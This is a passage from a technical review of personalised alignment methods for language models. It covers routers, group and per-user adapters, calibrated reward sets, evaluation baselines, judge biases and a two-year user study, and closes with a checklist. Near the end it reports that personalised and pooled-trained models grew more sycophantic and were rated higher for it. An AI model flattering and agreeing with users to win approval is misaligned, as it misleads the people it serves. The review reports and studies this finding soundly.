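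These studies put profiles in the prompt, so they don't measure routers directly. A router that reads only the profile has the same weakness, because it applies a group's expert to every question. A developer can test for this by sending the same factual question through each group's expert. The answers may vary in length and tone, but they should state the same facts. If the facts differ, the router also needs to read the prompt and use the shared model for factual questions. Those answers will lose some personalisation of style.

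### Heads that learned harmful preferences

Reward heads trained on anonymous choices can learn any preference that is common enough in the data, including harmful ones. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this risk for MiCRo and propose testing each head on safety datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH, in which people have marked the better of two answers. If a head gave unusually high scores to rejected answers, the developer would mask it so that it no longer affected the reward. They also suggest that people read the answers each head scores highest. They did not test either safeguard.

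A small routing weight is not enough to stop a harmful head from changing which answer scores higher. Suppose a harmful head has a weight of 0.1 and scores a dangerous answer 30 points above a safe one, while the other heads have a combined weight of 0.9 and score the safe answer 3 points higher. The dangerous answer gets the higher weighted score, because the harmful head adds 3.0 points in its favor and the other heads add only 2.7 points in favor of the safe answer.

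Shen and colleagues write that masking does not interfere with the second stage, in which the router learns from stated wishes. That is most plausible if the developer masks the head before this stage, so that the router never learns to rely on it. Masking later can give arbitrary results. If the weights for a request are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 and the developer removes the first head, rescaling raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25, although the router had treated both as nearly irrelevant.

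The test should use a head's scores, not a description of the prompts it handles. In the audit's 20-head model, three heads had descriptions that mentioned harmful or illegal requests. On the prompts where their weights were largest, these heads were 3 to 8 points more accurate than the average head. Masking them because of their descriptions would have removed some of the more accurate heads for dangerous requests.

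## Testing a routed system against simpler alternatives

A routed system usually has more trained parameters than the single model it is compared with, and it often receives more information about the user. Either difference can raise its score even if the router contributes nothing. To measure what routing adds, a developer has to change one thing at a time.

### Six comparisons

Suppose 70 percent of a sleep assistant's users want short answers and 30 percent want detailed ones. Each group's expert satisfies that group's users 80 percent of the time and the other group's users 40 percent. The router correctly classifies 85 percent of each group. The two single-model figures below are invented, and the others follow from these assumptions.

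| System | Users satisfied |
|---|---|
| Random routing | 60% |
| Single model | 65% |
| Always the majority's expert | 68% |
| Single model told what the router knows | 73% |
| Routed system | 74% |
| Perfect routing | 80% |

A paper could truthfully report that the router gains 9 points over the single model, even though 8 of those points come from information about the user and only 1 comes from using separate experts. The router also beats random routing by 14 points, but giving everybody the short-answer expert already achieves 8 of them. Perfect routing would beat that fixed choice by 12 points, and the router achieves half of that gain.

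Random routing is still a useful baseline. Shuffling the router's assignments among users keeps each expert's share of the traffic the same, and in this example it would satisfy 62 percent of users. If shuffling leaves the score unchanged, either the experts are interchangeable or the router assigns users no better than chance.

The sixth comparison, with equal numbers of trained parameters, needs two versions. Eight adapters of rank 8 have as many parameters as one adapter of rank 64, but a router that activates two of them uses a combined rank of 16. One version compares the routed system with a single adapter of rank 64, which matches its storage, and the other with a single adapter of rank 16, which matches its computation.

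### What the main papers ran

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for each of several styles of help, such as warm or concise, and a router that picks among them. The table compares their tests with those of CUMA and CoPL.

| Comparison | CUMA | CoPL | Persona Learning from Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model trained on everybody | Apparently only with the profile | Yes | No |
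| Single model told about the user | Yes | Yes | Yes, but untrained |
| Random routing | No | No | No |
| One expert for everybody | No | No | Yes |
| Perfect routing | No | Separate models for the true groups | In tutoring only |
| Equal trained parameters | Partly | Roughly | No |

Shen and colleagues compared MiCRo with a single head, with fixed mixture weights and with the best head for each quality.

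Sun and colleagues describe one run in CUMA's ablations, which removed both the routing and the profile, as a random baseline. It scored 32.2 percent on the values survey, about the same as the untrained model's 31.7 percent. This run does not test how CUMA's trained adapters would perform if users' profiles were shuffled.

The eight adapters in CUMA's rank-8 version together have as many parameters as the single rank-64 adapter, yet that version scored 9 points higher on the survey. This comparison only partly controls for size, because the rank-8 version also has routers, which bring its total parameter count to four times the single adapter's. But it also beat full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter, so size alone doesn't explain CUMA's lead.

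CoPL's tests match model size more closely. Each user's request runs through a shared adapter and one expert, both of rank 8. Choi and colleagues compared this setup with the single adapter of rank 64, which nearly equalled the experts, and with one of rank 16, which has the same number of active parameters. The experts beat the rank-16 adapter by 0.4 points with four groups and 1.4 with two.

### One private adapter for each user

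If tastes vary from person to person, a developer could skip groups and train an adapter for every user, as the earlier method OPPU does. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of such an adapter is specific to that user.

They trained adapters separately for users of LaMP, the benchmark of personal histories that PROPER also used, and looked for directions in the model's output space that the adapters shared. Thirty-two directions learned from one set of users, 0.8 percent of the dimensions, accounted for 54 to 68 percent of the squared size of other users' adapter updates, compared with 0.8 percent for random directions. Directions from random partitions of the same size also captured a good deal, so some of this overlap is unrelated to users, but directions from real users captured 14 to 21 percentage points more.

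A private adapter is also the same for every request. Sui and colleagues measured how much strengthening each shared direction would help on particular requests. The rankings of directions were more alike for two requests from the same user (a correlation of 0.40 on news articles) than for requests from different users (0.06). But differences between requests from the same user still made up 61 percent of the variation on news and 83 percent on films.

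Their own system, LINEUP, routes among 32 shared factors of rank 4, each smaller than an adapter for a whole group. It shortlists factors from the user's history, then uses the current request to help choose and weight four of them. Finally, it makes a small correction to the model's internal state using eight numbers fitted to each user.

| Method | Film tags, accuracy (%) | News categories, accuracy (%) | Average error in predicted ratings |
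|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 47.0 | 78.3 | 0.221 |
| Retrieved history in the prompt | 55.2 | 81.7 | 0.216 |
| Private adapter (OPPU) | 61.9 | 80.1 | 0.181 |
| LINEUP | 64.5 | 82.2 | 0.152 |

On news, putting the user's history in the prompt works better than a private adapter, and LINEUP improves on that prompt by only half a point. On films and ratings, training for the individual user matters much more.

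Sui and colleagues also tested a form of random routing, giving each user a random shortlist instead of one based on history. Film-tagging accuracy was 49.7 percent with the random shortlist, close to the score without personalisation, and 63.4 percent with the history-based one. Adding the eight personal numbers raised it to 64.5 percent. Leaving the request out of the routing lowered it to 58.5 percent. These tests are much stronger evidence for a router than a comparison with a single model would be.

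Each user's private adapter in these tests has 4.19 million parameters, while LINEUP adds 16 bytes per user. Even counting its shared parts, LINEUP needs less storage than private adapters when there are 17 or more users. At 1,024 users, LINEUP needs 151 megabytes and private adapters need 8.6 gigabytes. Private adapters also learn little from short histories. With a single past record per user, OPPU, which uses private adapters, scored 79.3 percent on news, 1 point higher than the model without personalisation, and LINEUP scored 80.6 percent.

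Choi and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each of ten users per group, on choices predicted by CoPL's graph network. With four groups, these models averaged 55.3 percent, slightly below the single model's 56.2 percent. Errors in these predicted choices may explain part of the poor performance.

The case against private adapters is therefore fairly strong, but it supports sharing parameters in general rather than preference groups in particular, because LINEUP has no groups. Its tests used Llama 2 7B, mostly with about 100 target users per task, and required the model to reproduce a user's own tags, ratings or titles. None of them required it to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

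### Combining persona adapters

In *Persona Learning from Feedback*, each adapter writes an answer, and a critic model comments on how to change it to fit the persona. A frozen copy of the base model receives the comment and supplies target probabilities for training the adapter on each token of its answer. Training skips answers the critic accepts. In a tutoring version, a simulated student's next reply replaces the comment.

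The router reads the request and picks at most one of two voices, warm or impersonal, and one of two depths, concise or thorough. It identified the intended combination in 426 of 499 test requests. For a user who wants both a voice and a depth, the system combines four adapters into one. Each selected persona and its opposite get the weights

$$w_{\text{selected}} = \frac14 + \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad w_{\text{opposite}} = \frac14 - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

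With $\lambda = 0.5$ for both, this is a plain average of the two selected adapters, which weakens both. With $\lambda = 1$, the warm and concise adapters get weights of 0.75 each, and the impersonal and thorough adapters get −0.25 each. The negative weights push the answer away from the unwanted styles. The sum is exactly equivalent to one adapter of rank 128, so the model still generates only one answer.

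On correctly routed requests, a language-model judge preferred the warm and concise mixture to the warm adapter alone 89 percent of the time and to the concise adapter alone 72 percent of the time. These rates count a tie as half a win. Other mixtures gained less. The impersonal and concise mixture was preferred over its two component adapters 51 and 53 percent of the time, and the warm and thorough mixture was preferred over the thorough adapter only 47 percent of the time.

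The complete system won 74 percent of comparisons with the base model and at least 74 percent against each single adapter applied to all users. It won 62 percent against a base model whose prompt contained the persona descriptions chosen by the same router. This comparison matters most here because both systems had the same information about the user. Three people judged 96 of these pairs, and the majority preferred the adapters in 43, preferred the prompt in 31, and tied in 22. The adapters' lead of 12 is about 1.4 standard deviations, so the human judgments also favor the adapters, but the difference could be due to chance.

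The router's advantage in the tutoring test depended on the mix of students. Half the simulated students wanted direct explanations and half wanted questions. Overall, the router won 63 percent of comparisons with the direct-explanation adapter. It won only 44 percent among students who wanted direct explanations, because it sometimes chose the wrong adapter, and 81 percent among those who wanted questions. If more than about 85 percent of students wanted direct explanations, always using the direct-explanation adapter would beat the router overall.

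Shen, Xia and colleagues did not train a single adapter on feedback for all four personas as a comparison. A model had rewritten every single-turn test request to state the user's wish, so such an adapter could learn to follow those wishes without a router. The results therefore support learning from feedback more clearly than they support separate adapters.

### Rewards that match the spread of opinion

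A developer who doesn't know which user made which choice can still try to represent how opinion divides. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to one. Each function votes for the answer it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted vote

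$$\hat p = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

equals the share of people who prefer $y_1$. If 70 percent of people prefer the short answer about sleep, a short-answer function with a weight of 0.7 and a detailed-answer function with 0.3 give exactly the right vote.

A few reward functions can closely approximate how a population splits between two answers. Suppose each person's choices follow some reward function, and a developer picks $k$ people at random and weights their functions equally. If a share $p$ of the population prefers the first answer, the expected squared error on that pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With eight functions, the expected error is at most about 0.031, and some set of eight people must do at least that well. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so Halpern and colleagues train the functions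 one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones.

On four datasets, two to four trained functions had a lower squared error than any single reward function could achieve, but the comparison required the single function to predict that everyone prefers the same response in each pair. If people split 63 to 37, the average majority on one of the datasets, that prediction is off by 0.37 and the squared error is 0.137. Predicting an even split for every pair would reduce the squared error to 0.017, and two equally weighted functions that always disagreed would make that prediction without having learned anything. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would be a much better baseline because it could match the 63 percent with a reward difference of 0.53.

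The method is useful in practice because a developer can train a separate policy on each function. An assistant could then show an answer from each policy or let users pick one. It could also draw a policy at random according to the weights, but fewer people would get the answer they prefer than if everyone got the majority's answer. Calibration to a population doesn't identify what any one user wants, so the system still needs a router or a choice by the user.

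### What the test data can show

| Dataset | Where the preferences come from | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| RPR | A criterion stated for each pair | The system can follow a stated criterion |
| PersonalLLM | Scores from ten reward models, weighted differently for each simulated user | It can recover mixtures of known tastes |
| UltraFeedback-P | Simulated users who each value one quality | It can find groups that researchers planted |
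| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | It works on real choices, with few per person |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | It works on real choices across countries and languages |

The first three datasets are useful for finding faults because the right answer is known. A method that can't find planted groups is unlikely to find subtler ones. But finding planted groups doesn't show whether real users form such groups, how large those groups are, or how consistently their members choose.

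PRISM's participants are real, but the dataset is poorly suited to measuring some kinds of taste. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the models in PRISM were told to keep answers under 50 words so that length would not decide the ratings. The detailed plan about sleep therefore could not have appeared. Participants also wrote their own prompts, which makes it hard to separate differences in taste from differences in topic.

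Measuring performance for new users also requires splitting the data by participant. Sun and colleagues report 8,016 participants for PRISM, but it has 1,500 participants and 8,011 conversations, so they may have counted conversations as people. If they also split the data by conversation, some people's choices would be in both the training and test sets, and the score would be less informative about new users.

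Random errors by a language-model judge make a real gain look smaller. If the judge agrees with users 80 percent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the system, a true win rate of 60 percent appears as 56 percent. Systematic errors can produce an apparent gain that users wouldn't notice. Shen, Xia and colleagues reduce one such error, position bias, by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties. But their judge is given a description of the preference that closely resembles the one used to train the adapters. Its verdicts measure how well an answer fits that description, and a real person with the preference might still dislike the answer.

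Kirk and colleagues measured the problem directly by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. Over the whole population, GPT-4o's rankings of four systems correlated almost perfectly with the participants' rankings. When it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite system 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 percent of the time. The comparison that matters for routing is between a personalised model and one trained on pooled choices. These were the top two systems, and the simulation reversed their order.

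The order in which the systems were listed also had a strong effect. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the first system listed as best in 45 percent of trials and the last as best in 7 percent. People's rates were much closer to an even 25 percent.

### Real people, two years later

PRISM-X is the closest of these studies to a test with real users over time. In 2025, 530 people who had contributed to PRISM in 2023 returned for blind conversations with four systems. The personalised system used a short sequence of learned input vectors for each person, built as a weighted combination of shared components. The weights resemble a router's, but training fits them directly to each person, and the model has no separate experts.

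| System | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with the original model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everybody's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | – |
| User information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training therefore produced three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Personalisation added the remaining 1.5 points, a statistically significant difference, but people did not rank either trained model first significantly more often after the full conversation. A developer who had compared the personalised model only with the original would have credited personalisation with almost the whole improvement.

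The poor result for prompting calls for caution because those models wrote the shortest replies, and every extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues still found a significant lead for the personalised model over the original. They also note that prompting probably works better with stronger models. Both trained models had also become more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree), and people gave higher ratings for this.

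Of the participants who returned after two years, 92 percent agreed that their 2023 description of how an AI should behave still applied, which provides some support for storing a user's preferences. But each person took part in one session, lasting 52 minutes on average, so the study can't show whether people remain satisfied over weeks of use.

Deployed assistants mostly personalise by adding custom instructions or remembered details to the prompt, according to Kirk and colleagues. A routed system therefore has to beat a single model that is told about the user. The published tests of CUMA, CoPL and *Persona Learning from Feedback* used datasets and simulated users, not a live service. None of these papers includes a statement from a developer that a deployed assistant routes users to group-specific reward models or adapters.

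### A checklist for a claimed gain

1. Find the score of a single trained model that received the same information about the user. If the paper has none, the gain may come entirely from that information.
2. Look for shuffled assignments and for each expert used on everybody. The second comparison should use the proportions of groups expected in practice, because a balanced test flatters the router.
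3. Check that a single adapter matches the routed system in stored parameters, and another in active ones.
4. See how much of the distance to perfect routing the router covers.
5. Ask who made the choices. For a claim about people, at least one test should use real choices, with separate users in training and testing.
6. If a language model judged the answers, look for both presentation orders, a control for length and a comparison with individual users' own choices. The judge should not also have supplied the training rewards.
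7. Compare the gain with the variation between training runs, and look at the pairs on which the groups disagree. A router has little to contribute on the others.
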